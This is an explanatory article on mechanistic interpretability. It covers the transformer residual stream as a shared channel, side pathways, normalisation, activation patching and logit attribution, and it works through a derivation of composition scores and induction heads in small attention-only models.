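# The residual stream as a shared communication channel in transformers, and how side pathways complicate circuit analysis

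## What a transformer computes and what the residual stream is

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, turns a text into a sequence of vectors, one for each position in the input. Each layer adds to these vectors, and the last layer yields a prediction of the next word. The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. Researchers often describe it as a communication channel shared by all the parts of the network, because they take their input from this sum and add their output back to it. The description comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a study from the AI company Anthropic.

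The idea matters most in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its weights and internal activations, often by looking for circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) defines a circuit as a set of components or features (nodes) and the information flows between them (edges) in the model's computational graph that together contribute to a particular behaviour. Circuits are much easier to map when all information passing between components goes through one known place. Some newer designs add other routes, and how these affect circuit analysis depends on details of the standard design that introductory accounts tend to skip.

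### From text to logits

A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens in the models Elhage and colleagues studied). The embedding matrix holds one learned vector for every token in the vocabulary. The model looks up the vector for each token in the text, and these vectors are the starting state of the residual stream. Each vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

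The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer consists of an attention block, which contains several attention heads working in parallel, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). After the last layer, multiplying the vector at each position by the unembedding matrix gives one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The logits at the final position give the model's prediction of the next token.

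An attention head moves information from one position to another. Let $x_i$ be the stream vector at position $i$. The head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i .$$

These are short vectors, often of 64 or 128 entries. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$, divided by the square root of the head's dimension, gives a score for that pair of positions. A softmax over $j$ turns the scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$, which are positive and add up to one. In a decoder, the variant that generates text from left to right, a mask sets the weight on every later position to zero. The head's output at position $i$ is then

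$$a_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j .$$

Queries and keys therefore settle where the head attends, while the value and output matrices settle what it moves from there.

The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies its input by a matrix $W_{in}$ that typically has several times more rows than the stream has entries, applies a nonlinear function to each result, and multiplies by a second matrix $W_{out}$ to return to the width of the stream. Each of the intermediate numbers is a neuron. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats a neuron as a pair of weight vectors, one that it matches against the stream and one that it adds to the stream in proportion to its activation. The MLP's output is then itself a sum, with one term for each neuron and a constant bias. Many recent models use gated MLPs, or a set of MLPs of which only a few run for each token,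 but the output is added to the stream in the same way.

### The stream as a sum

No component overwrites the stream. Let $x_i^{\ell}$ stand for the vector at position $i$ after $\ell$ layers, $a_i^{k,h}$ for the output of head $h$ in layer $k$, and $m_i^{k}$ for the output of that layer's MLP. The state that enters layer $\ell+1$ is

$$x_i^{\ell} = E[t_i] + p_i + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \Big( \sum_h a_i^{k,h} + m_i^{k} \Big),$$

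where $E[t_i]$ is the embedding of the token at position $i$ and $p_i$ is a position embedding, a vector that marks the place in the sequence. GPT-2 and other older models have the term $p_i$. As Zhang and colleagues note, modern models mostly leave it out and use rotary position embeddings instead, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the position and add nothing to the stream.

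This equation is exact for any text and any weights. Although the stream is a sum of the writes, the writes themselves are complicated functions of the text, because the output of layer 10, for example, depends through softmaxes and neurons on what layers 1 to 9 wrote. Researchers can use the sum to measure how much a component contributed to the stream, but they need further analysis to explain why it did so, which is largely the aim of circuit analysis. They commonly multiply a component's output matrix by a later component's input matrix and treat the product, called the "virtual weights", as a direct connection between the two.

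The usual description of attention hides the fact that heads in the same layer add independently. In the original formulation the model stacks the result vectors of all heads into one long vector and multiplies it by a single large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can cut this matrix into blocks, one for each head, and that the product then falls apart:

$$\left[\, W_O^{1} \;\; W_O^{2} \;\; \cdots \,\right] \begin{bmatrix} r^{1} \\ r^{2} \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = W_O^{1} r^{1} + W_O^{2} r^{2} + \cdots$$

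The only difference is that stacking is faster on a graphics processor. All heads in a layer take the same stream state as input, so no head receives another's output until the next layer. In most current models, the MLP comes after the attention block, and its input is the stream with the heads' outputs already added. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that some models, such as Google's PaLM, run the two in parallel, so the MLP gets the same input as the heads.

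In the equations above, a vector from one position enters the calculation for another only through the sum over $j$ inside the attention head. The embedding, the MLP, the normalisation and the unembedding each take one vector at position $i$ and return one vector at position $i$. If every attention weight fell on the current position, the model could predict the next token only from the current token (and its place in the sequence, if there is a position embedding), however many layers it had.

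### Normalisation and the scale it leaves behind

The formulas so far leave out one step. Modern transformers normalise the stream before each component takes it in, and once more before the unembedding. LayerNorm, the older form, computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta ,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the vector's entries, $\sigma$ their standard deviation, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ learned vectors, and $\odot$ multiplication entry by entry. RMSNorm, which is common in newer models, skips the mean and usually the bias $\beta$, and divides by the root mean square of the entries. The normalised copy goes to the component. The stream itself stays as it was, so the exact sum survives.

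Most of this operation doesn't complicate analysis. Subtracting the mean is a fixed linear map that removes the vector's component along one direction. Scaling by $\gamma$ is multiplication by a diagonal matrix, and $\beta$ is an added constant. These three steps can be merged into the weights and biases of the next component, and common interpretability software does this automatically. The division by $\sigma$ can't be merged into fixed weights because $\sigma$ depends on the input.

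Suppose a stream vector is the sum of two writes at right angles to each other, with lengths 3 and 4. The sum has length 5, so RMSNorm scales the first write to a length of 3/5, or 0.6 (up to a constant). Without the second write, RMSNorm would scale the first to 3/3, or 1, and every later component would receive it more strongly. The stream is therefore only conditionally linear. For a given input with its scale held fixed, a component receives a weighted sum of earlier writes, but changing one write also changes the weights on the others.

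The scale can vary widely even within one text. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured stream vectors in GPT-2 Medium and found that the one at the first position grows to nearly ten times the length of the others, so a write of a given size counts for roughly a tenth as much there. Researchers usually handle this by freezing the scale at its value in the original run. Baroni and colleagues instead replaced $\sigma$ with a constant, one normalisation step at a time, while fine-tuning each of the four GPT-2 models. The prediction loss rose by only about 0.03 to 0.1 on a filtered test set, although the altered models became overconfident. This suggests that models of this class hardly depend on the varying scale. However, the fine-tuning took more compute and was less stable for larger models, and they did not test newer model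 families.

### A complete intermediate state

In a standard decoder, the residual stream vectors at all positions after layer $\ell$, together written $X^{\ell}$, form a complete intermediate state, which means they determine everything the rest of the forward pass computes. Circuit analysis relies on this property.

The proof takes a few lines. Layer $\ell+1$ forms its queries, keys and values by normalising the vectors in $X^{\ell}$ and multiplying them by fixed matrices. The attention weights follow from the queries and keys, the head outputs from the weights and values, and the MLP outputs from the stream with the head outputs in it. The sum of all this is $X^{\ell+1}$, and nothing else goes into it. So there is a fixed function with $X^{\ell+1} = F_{\ell+1}(X^{\ell})$, and the same argument applies at each layer up to the last, $L$:

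$$\text{logits} = W_U \,\mathrm{norm}\big( F_L( \cdots F_{\ell+1}(X^{\ell}) \cdots ) \big).$$

The model uses the tokens only once, to look up embeddings, so they do not appear on the right-hand side. Any information about them that reaches a later layer must therefore be in $X^{\ell}$.

Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this argument under the name "residual Markov property" in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, and test it. They ran SmolLM2-135M, a small open model with 30 layers, on the questions "What is the capital of Australia?" and "What language is spoken in France?". Then they replaced the second run's streams with the first run's at one layer and let the model continue. Whichever layer they chose, the output distribution matched the first run's exactly, and the model answered "Canberra". The same was true for all 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B. The proof guarantees this result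 unless the software contains a route that the equations leave out, so the test is useful for checking new designs, where a mismatch would reveal such a route.

The keys and values that language models cache to speed up generation seem to hold no information that the residual stream lacks. Qasim and colleagues recomputed them from the stream in six models of up to 4 billion parameters, and they matched exactly in layers with ordinary attention. In Gemma 3-4B, however, 29 of 34 layers attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens. There the values matched but the keys did not, and a version that ran without the cache dropped to near chance on a multiple-choice benchmark. Qasim and colleagues attribute the mismatch to rotations that count positions from the start of the window. If that is right, the recomputation lacked a position index and the correct attention window, neither of which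 depends on the words of the text, so the stream was not missing any content.

The property has three practical limits. It holds for all positions together but not for one alone, because the next layer's heads also use the streams at other positions. It covers only one forward pass, because when the model generates another token, that token starts at the first layer, where its heads attend to keys and values computed from streams earlier than $X^{\ell}$. Finally, it holds between layers but can fail within one. In a parallel layer, the MLP's input is the state before the heads' outputs are added, so the sum of that state and the heads' outputs is not enough to compute the rest of the pass.

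### The basic tools

Ablation removes a component's contribution, or replaces it with a neutral value, to see what changes. The simplest replacement is zero, but *The Hydra Effect* (2023) warns that this typically takes a network outside the range of activations it met in training, so the damage may come as much from giving later layers unfamiliar input as from losing the component. Resample ablation inserts the component's activation on some other text and averages the effect over many such texts. Mean ablation inserts the component's average activation over a dataset. For example, Baroni and colleagues set three neurons in the last MLP of GPT-2 Medium to their mean activation, and the loss rose. The same ablation had no effect in the version of the model with a constant scale, which implies that these neurons act mainly by changing $\sigma$.

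Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. If $f$ measures the output, usually as the difference between two logits, the effect of patching activation $a$ is

$$\Delta = f\big(x_{\text{corrupt}};\; a \leftarrow a(x_{\text{clean}})\big) - f(x_{\text{corrupt}}).$$

Researchers can run a model on the prompt "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", then run it again with the names exchanged. If copying one head's output from the first run into the second shifts the prediction towards "Mary", that output carries information about which name to give. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying from the clean run into the corrupted one, as in this example, tests what restores the behaviour, while copying the other way tests what breaks it. By the completeness property, patching the whole stream at one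 layer always transfers the whole answer, so it doesn't show where in that layer the relevant information is. Patches become informative when they replace less, such as one position or one head's output.

The logit lens applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix directly to an intermediate stream vector, skipping the remaining layers. Elhage and colleagues credit it to the LessWrong user nostalgebraist. Halfway through a model processing "The capital of France is", "Paris" might already appear among the lens's top few tokens. An intermediate vector may not make sense when decoded this way, because training fits the unembedding only to the final state.

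Direct logit attribution applies the same matrix to a single write instead of the whole stream, with the scale frozen at its value from the actual run. It might show that one head in a late layer adds 2 to the logit of "Paris" while another subtracts 0.5. Because the final stream is a sum and the scale is fixed, the contributions of all writes add up exactly to the logit, apart from a constant bias. But a write's contribution is only a rough guide to the effect of removing it, because removal changes the scale. Baroni and colleagues compared the two quantities for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, and found an average gap of 49% of the size of the true direct effect. In the version without LayerNorm, the gap was zero.

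### Side pathways

All of these tools assume to some degree that the stream carries everything. Elhage and colleagues call it "the only pathway" by which an arbitrary early MLP layer can communicate with an arbitrary late one. A side pathway is a route by which information reaches a component, or enters the stream after the first layer, without the stream having carried it there. Biases enter at every layer but do not count, because they are the same for every text. Rotary position embeddings come closer to counting, because they reach the heads from outside the stream. But the rotation depends on a token's position and not on the token itself, so it is the same in two prompts of equal length and does not interfere with swapping streams between them.

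Side pathways take three forms. In one, the model looks up a vector $e^{\ell}[t_i]$ that depends only on the token's identity, often scales it by a gate (a learned factor computed from the current state), and adds it to the stream at a later layer. The per-layer embeddings in Google's Gemma 3n and Gemma 4 work this way, and a table indexed by the last few tokens is similar. The stream is still an exact sum, with one more term. But $X^{\ell}$ is no longer complete, because later layers use the token identities again. If the model in the Canberra experiment had had such a table, its later layers would have combined streams about Australia with vectors looked up for the words of the question about France.

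Another kind of side pathway gives a component inputs that don't come from the stream. For example, an attention head might take its value vector from a table, $v_j = u[t_j]$, instead of computing $W_V x_j$. The head still writes its output to the stream, where direct logit attribution can detect it. Changing the stream at position $j$ can alter how strongly the head attends to that position, through the key, but not what the head copies from it. The copied content doesn't depend on any earlier component, although ordinary analysis would look for its source in the earlier layers.

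Other designs keep several streams instead of one. Each position then has $n$ vectors. Every component takes in a mixture of them and distributes its output among them, and the model may also mix the vectors between layers. The other streams are side pathways relative to any single stream, because information can leave it, travel in another stream and return some layers later. All $n$ streams at all positions together still form the complete intermediate state, so a researcher who patches or decodes only one stream is working with part of that state.

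## Reading circuits through the stream in small attention-only models

Elhage and colleagues developed the shared-channel reading on transformers with zero, one and two layers and no MLPs, trying to work out from the weights what each model computes. Most of these models have 12 heads per layer and 64 dimensions per head, which gives a stream of 768 entries. A researcher can write the whole of a model this small as a sum of paths from the input tokens to the output logits and examine the paths one by one. Much of the vocabulary of circuit analysis comes from these derivations.

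### Why they call the stream a channel

In their vocabulary, a component "reads" when it multiplies the stream vector by an input matrix, and "writes" when it multiplies its result by an output matrix and adds the product to the stream. The first reason for calling the stream a channel is that it does no processing itself, so the vector stays the same between one write and the next read.

The second reason is that the stream is linear. Apart from normalisation, layers read from it and write to it by matrix multiplication. Elhage and colleagues note that this is unusual, since even the residual networks common in image recognition apply a nonlinear function to the stream or to what a layer reads from it.

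Linearity also means that the stream has no privileged basis, so the architecture gives no special meaning to its individual coordinates. Let $Q$ be any rotation of the stream. Replace every output matrix $W$ (including the embedding) by $QW$ and every input matrix $R$ (including the unembedding) by $RQ^\top$. Then

$$R Q^\top Q W = R W ,$$

and the model's predictions stay the same although every coordinate of the stream has a new value. It therefore makes little sense to ask what the 300th entry stands for. MLP neurons are different, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. The argument only covers what the equations allow, and training might still favour some coordinates. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an online series of interpretability articles, returned to the subject in March 2023 with a piece on privileged bases in the residual stream.

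Information stays in the stream until some component deletes it by writing its negative. Components can keep their messages apart by writing to different subspaces, meaning sets of directions at right angles to each other. A head with 64 dimensions reads and writes only a small part of a 768-dimensional stream, so two heads can easily use separate parts. Space is still scarce, because a typical MLP has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers and the later layers each contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues expected a vector this crowded to be unusually hard to interpret, so they preferred to study the connections that run through it. They also saw hints that some neurons and heads clear space by deleting old content, a possibility that matters more in large models.

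### Virtual weights and a worked example

If one component writes with the matrix $W$ and a later one reads with the matrix $R$, their virtual weights are the product $RW$, however many layers lie between them. To compare connections, Elhage and colleagues reduce each product to one number, the composition score:

$$\text{score}(R, W) = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F \, \lVert W \rVert_F} .$$

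The Frobenius norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 0 if the reader picks up nothing that the writer can write, and it can't exceed 1.

As an example, take a stream with four dimensions, two writers and one reader. Each writer turns two internal activations into a stream vector, and the reader extracts two numbers from the stream:

$$W_A = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \\ 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{bmatrix}, \quad
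W_B = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \quad
R = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix} .$$

Suppose A's activations are (2, 1) and B's are (1, 2). A writes (1, 0, 6, 3) and B writes (1, 2, 0, 2), so the stream holds (2, 2, 6, 5). A's write is more than twice as long as B's (6.8 against 3). But the reader takes only the first two entries, (2, 2), and most of that comes from B, which supplied (1, 2) while A supplied (1, 0).

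The weights alone point the same way. The virtual weights are

$$R W_A = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad R W_B = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix},$$

and the scores are $1/(\sqrt{2}\sqrt{19}) \approx 0.16$ for A and $\sqrt{2}/(\sqrt{2}\sqrt{3}) \approx 0.58$ for B.

Unrelated matrices overlap by chance, so scores should be compared with a baseline. For randomly oriented matrices in a stream of $d$ dimensions, the expected score is about $1/\sqrt{d}$. That is 0.5 here, so A's connection to the reader is much weaker than chance and B's is slightly stronger. With 768 dimensions, the baseline falls to about 0.036. The practical maximum also falls. If two matrices both use the same 64 directions equally, the score is $1/\sqrt{64}$, or 0.125. A score of 0.1 between two heads can therefore mean a strong connection, although real heads use some directions more than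 others and can score higher.

The score measures what a connection can carry, which may differ from what it carries on a particular text. If A's activations were (0, 10), A would write (10, 0, 0, 30) and the reader would receive far more from A than from B, but the scores would be the same. The scores also miss the effect of deletion. Suppose a component between the writers and the reader reads the first entry of the stream and writes its negative. The reader then gets (0, 2) instead of (2, 2). The virtual weights $RW_B$ don't change, because the cancellation comes along another path, from B through the deleting component to the reader. To find out how one component affects another, a researcher has to add up all the paths between them.

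### An attention head as one operation

To find all the paths in a model, Elhage and colleagues first rewrite the attention head. Of the three steps that produce its output, computing the values and multiplying by the output matrix act on each position's vector separately, while mixing the values acts across positions. The tensor product (also called the Kronecker product) expresses both kinds of step in one notation. For matrices $A$ and $W$, it is the large block matrix

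$$A \otimes W = \begin{bmatrix} A_{11} W & A_{12} W & \cdots \\ A_{21} W & A_{22} W & \cdots \\ \vdots & \vdots & \ddots \end{bmatrix} .$$

Stack the stream vectors of all positions into one long column $x$. Multiplying $x$ by $A \otimes W$ gives $\sum_j A_{ij} W x_j$ at position $i$, so $A$ determines which positions contribute and $W$ determines what happens to each vector. With $\mathrm{Id}$ for the identity matrix, the three steps become

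$$h(x) = (\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_O)\,(A \otimes \mathrm{Id})\,(\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_V)\, x .$$

Tensor products obey the rule $(A \otimes B)(C \otimes D) = AC \otimes BD$. Applying it twice collapses the three steps into one:

$$h(x) = (A \otimes W_O W_V)\, x .$$

The attention weights simplify in a similar way. The dot product $(W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j)$ equals $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$. Four matrices therefore reduce to two:

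$$W_{OV} = W_O W_V, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K .$$

Computing attention this way would be inefficient, because the combined matrices are much larger than their factors. Their rank is still at most the head's dimension, so with a head dimension of 64, a 768-by-768 matrix $W_{OV}$ can move at most 64 independent directions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) uses the same rearrangement and also credits Kobayashi and colleagues (2021) for it.

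All the nonlinearity in this head is in the attention weights. If a researcher runs the model once, records $A$ for every head, and forces those values in a second run, everything else is a chain of matrix multiplications. Elhage and colleagues call this "freezing" the attention patterns. In an attention-only model without normalisation, the logits are then a linear function of the input tokens, so researchers can split the model into paths.

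### No layers: a table of word pairs

The simplest transformer embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. Represent each token as a one-hot vector, with a 1 at its place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. The embedding matrix $W_E$ turns this into a stream vector, and the whole model is

$$T = W_U W_E .$$

This product has one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary, and its entries give the logit of each possible next token after each current token. Since no information moves between positions, the model can at best approximate bigram statistics, the frequencies with which one token follows another. It generally can't match them exactly because all information must pass through a stream with far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens.

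The same product appears in every larger transformer as the "direct path" from a token's embedding to the logits. Other parts of the model also predict which tokens follow which, so training leaves the direct path to fill the gaps. Elhage and colleagues found that it often covers pairs that general grammatical rules don't explain, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". Bigram prediction in a full model may use more than this path. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) describes very sparse subnetworks inside trained language models that are necessary and sufficient for basic next-token predictions.

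### One layer: source, current token, next token

A layer of attention adds each head's output to the stream, so the layer as a whole multiplies the stream by the identity plus a sum over heads. The one-layer model is a product of three factors:

$$T = (\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U)\Big(\mathrm{Id} + \sum_h A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h\Big)(\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_E) .$$

Multiplying out the brackets turns the product of layers into a sum of paths:

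$$T = \mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U W_E \;+\; \sum_h A^h \otimes \big(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\big) .$$

This is the path expansion. With 12 heads there are 13 paths: the direct path and one path through each head.

Two matrices, each with a row and a column for every token, describe a head in terms of tokens. The OV circuit, $W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$, gives how attending to a given token affects every output logit. The QK circuit, $W_E^\top W_{QK}^h W_E$, gives the attention score between every current token and every earlier token. Together they describe three-token patterns that Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, which consist of an earlier source token, the current token, and a next token that becomes more likely. In "keep … in mind", for example, the head attends from "in" back to "keep" and raises the logit of "mind".

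Most heads in the one-layer models use much of their capacity for copying. The OV circuit raises the logit of whatever token the head attends to, and the QK circuit directs attention to tokens that could plausibly come next. The tokeniser encodes "Ralph" as one token after a space but splits it into "R" and "alph" without one, so some heads copy the name by attending from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and predicting "alph".

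To count copying heads, Elhage and colleagues used the eigenvalues of the OV circuit. A positive eigenvalue means some combination of tokens raises its own logits. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were significantly copying, which agreed with their reading of the individual entries. They warn that the measure isn't proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still make some tokens lower their own logits.

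The path expansion also explains some of the model's mistakes. A head stores a three-token pattern as two separate tables, one relating the source token to the current token and one relating the source token to the next token. If the head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because neither table links the preposition to the noun. Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in the heads they studied.

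Position complicates the tables slightly. The models in this study add position embeddings only to the inputs of queries and keys, so positions influence where a head attends but never enter the stream. If a model adds them to the stream, both circuits gain extra terms. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) splits the OV circuit of such a model into a token-dependent part and a position-dependent part, and splits the QK circuit similarly. Rotary embeddings change the attention scores but not the OV circuit. *RoVE* (2026) analyses a variant that rotates the values too, so a head has a different OV matrix, $W_O R_\delta W_V$, for each distance $\delta$ between tokens, where $R_\delta$ is the rotation for that distance.

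A one-layer model is more than a list of bigrams and skip-trigrams. The softmax makes source tokens compete, so an earlier token can suppress a pattern that involves another. Suppose the next token is "yes" after "north up:" and "south down:", and "no" after "north down:" and "south up:". A list of skip-trigrams gives each earlier token a fixed number of points for "yes" over "no" and adds them up. The two "yes" texts together contain the same words as the two "no" texts, so the two pairs have equal totals, and the list can't favour "yes" in both texts of the first pair and "no" in both texts of the second.

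Two attention heads can solve the task. If "south" is present, the first head attends almost entirely to it and writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to the second word and writes "yes" for "up" and "no" for "down". The second head writes nothing if "north" is present, and otherwise writes "no" for "up" and "yes" for "down". Elhage and colleagues mention in a note that attention depends on all the source tokens, but their skip-trigram tables don't show how those tokens compete for attention. The path expansion is still exact, because it takes the actual attention weights $A^h$ as given.

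Each expanded OV circuit is also very large, with 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. An entry of zero may only mean that another head does the same job. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding the one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database. Every parameter has a meaning in terms of tokens, but nobody can keep all of them in mind.

### Two layers: heads that build on other heads

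A second layer contributes another factor of the same form:

$$T = (\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U)\Big(\mathrm{Id} + \sum_{h_2} A^{h_2} \otimes W_{OV}^{h_2}\Big)\Big(\mathrm{Id} + \sum_{h_1} A^{h_1} \otimes W_{OV}^{h_1}\Big)(\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_E) .$$

Multiplied out, this contains the direct path, one term for each head in either layer, and one for each pair of heads:

$$\sum_{h_2}\sum_{h_1} \big(A^{h_2} A^{h_1}\big) \otimes \big(W_U W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E\big) .$$

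A two-layer attention-only model with 12 heads per layer has 1 + 24 + 144 = 169 paths: one direct path, 24 through a single head, and 144 through one head in each layer. In the two-head paths, the second head moves what the first has already moved. This is called V-composition because the first head's output enters the second head's value vector. *Formulation* (Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii, 2024) points out that the product of two heads has the same form as a single head, with its own attention pattern and OV matrix. Elhage and colleagues call this product a virtual attention head.

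Two heads that each attend to the previous token form a virtual head that attends two tokens back. In an exercise from the Transformer Circuits Thread, readers build one by hand with four-dimensional heads. The first head copies four dimensions from the previous token. The second copies three new dimensions from the previous token, plus one that the first head had already moved there. The pair uses seven-eighths of its capacity to copy information from one token back and one-eighth to copy it from two back, so neither head has to be used entirely for the second task.

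The logit expansion treats the attention weights as given, but in the second layer they too depend on what the first layer wrote. Write $e_i$ for the embedding at position $i$ and $u_i$ for what one first-layer head added there. The attention score of a second-layer head then has four parts:

$$(e_i + u_i)^\top W_{QK} (e_j + u_j) = e_i^\top W_{QK} e_j + e_i^\top W_{QK} u_j + u_i^\top W_{QK} e_j + u_i^\top W_{QK} u_j .$$

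The first term is the same as in a one-layer model. In the second, the earlier head has changed the key, which is called K-composition. In the third, it has changed the query, which is called Q-composition. In the fourth, it has changed both. With all 12 first-layer heads included, the query and key each have 13 possible sources, so each second-layer head has 169 terms in its score.

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) defines the three kinds of composition by which of the later head's matrices reads from a subspace that the earlier head has affected. For each kind, the composition score uses a different product:

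| Kind | Where the earlier head's output enters | Product in the score | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | query | $W_{QK}^{h_2\top} W_{OV}^{h_1}$ | where the later head attends |
| K-composition | key | $W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}$ | where the later head attends |
| V-composition | value | $W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}$ | what the later head moves |

The two-sided term has no row of its own and doesn't need one if the aim is only to screen for strong connections. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) proves that the term's normalised score can't exceed the Q- or K-composition score for the same pair of heads.

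Elhage and colleagues calculated all three scores for every pair of heads in one two-layer model and subtracted the average for random matrices of the same shape. Most pairs scored well below this average. Their original diagram showed only one notable pattern, K-composition between a single first-layer head and several second-layer heads.

That diagram was wrong because the software had reordered the matrices in each product to save time. Reordering preserves the eigenvalues but can change the Frobenius norm. For K-composition, the result measured how much the later head builds its query from the same subspace that the earlier head moved information into. The corrected diagram still shows the main connection as important, but it also shows that two of the second-layer heads also depend on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The model therefore has more composition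 than the original article describes.

The composition score also has weaknesses. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, note that it gives most weight to the few directions in which a matrix is strongest. It also changes if one rescales the stream's directions and compensates in the next matrix, even though the model computes the same thing. Their alternative, the projection kernel, ignores the sizes of the weights and measures only how much two 64-dimensional subspaces overlap. They tried both measures on a public two-layer attention-only model, pairing each of two heads that attend to the previous token with the second-layer head that most clearly relies on them. The projection kernel was high for both pairs and low for all others. The composition score was high for only one of the two pairs and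 was noisier elsewhere. A low composition score is therefore weak evidence that two heads don't interact.

Elhage and colleagues checked the role of V-composition with an ablation as well. Virtual heads exist only in the expanded equations, so there is no single activation to set to zero. Instead they ran the model several times with the original attention patterns frozen:

1. In the first of these runs they saved each head's output and added zero to the stream in its place, which leaves only the direct path.
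2. In the next run they added the saved outputs to the stream, which brings back the paths through one head.
3. Repeating the procedure brings back paths through two heads, and in a deeper model three or more.

The change in loss between runs shows how much each group of paths contributes. In the two-layer model, the virtual heads made little difference, and the second-layer heads mattered more than the first-layer ones. But freezing the attention patterns keeps all Q- and K-composition in place, so the test doesn't measure their effect. The first-layer heads could have a small direct effect on the logits and still determine where the second-layer heads attend.

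### An induction head, step by step

The study's best-known result is the induction head, which looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that came after it will come next again. The induction head is connected by K-composition to a previous-token head in the layer below.

Take a text with an invented name in two tokens, "Ka" and "zim". It begins "Ka zim ran Ka", with a special marker at the start, and the model has to predict the next token. After the first layer the stream at each position holds two things relevant here:

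| Position | Embedding | Written by the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | start marker | start marker (it can only attend to itself) |
| 1 | Ka | start marker |
| 2 | zim | Ka |
| 3 | ran | zim |
| 4 | Ka | ran |

The previous-token head reads the embedding at one position and writes a copy of it to a different subspace at the next position. At position 2, the stream then contains both "zim" and the information that "Ka" came before it.

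In the second layer, the induction head at position 4 forms its query from the embedding of the current token, "Ka". Its key matrix ignores the embeddings at the earlier positions and reads from the subspace with the copies. The relevant part of the attention score is

$$e_i^\top W_{QK}^{h_2} u_j \approx e_i^\top W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} e_{j-1} ,$$

which compares the current token with the token before position $j$. Only position 2 has "Ka" in that place. Suppose the match gives a score of 8, the start marker gets 4, and every other position gets 0. The softmax then puts about 98% of the attention on position 2.

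The value matrix reads the other subspace at position 2, which holds the embedding of "zim". The output matrix writes this to the stream at position 4 in a form that the unembedding turns into a higher logit for "zim". If "zim" comes next, the head at position 5 finds the match at position 3 and predicts "ran". If the current token hasn't occurred before, the start marker has the highest score and, with the same numbers and five positions, would get about 93% of the attention. Elhage and colleagues observed that induction heads attend to the start marker when they find no match and then do nothing, since the value vector there is small.

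An induction head should work even on nonsense because, unlike the one-layer model's copying heads, it doesn't need to have learned that one token can plausibly follow another. Elhage and colleagues tested this on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the heads attended to the right places. They also examined the weights. Copying requires positive eigenvalues in the OV circuit, and matching tokens requires positive eigenvalues in the K-composition term of the QK circuit. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both. This is some independent support, because they had selected the heads by the size of their K-composition, which doesn't determine its sign.

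However, K-composition is only one of many terms in the attention score. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) builds the minimal mechanism from a matching matrix and a shift by one position and applies it to repeated random vectors. It notes that in a real model the weights also have to suppress the other terms before the K-composition term can control attention.

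Only the connection between the previous-token head and the second-layer head explains the behaviour. From its attention map alone, the second-layer head would appear to find the right token by itself, while the previous-token head, viewed alone, seems to do little of interest. Some methods can miss the connection, and Elhage and colleagues give gradient-based attribution as an example. When the softmax already puts nearly all the attention on one position, a small change in the key barely affects the output, so the method assigns the key little importance.

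*Induction heads*, an illustrated online walkthrough, describes another way to build an induction head, using Q-composition. The first head finds the earlier "Ka" and copies its position into the stream at the current token. The second head adds one to that position and attends there. This requires position embeddings in the stream, where a head's value matrix can read them. The models of Elhage and colleagues keep positions out of the stream, as do models with rotary embeddings, so they can't use this version directly. A model could still compute positions itself, but according to the walkthrough, there is no known evidence that one has built induction heads this way.

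### What the derivation leaves out

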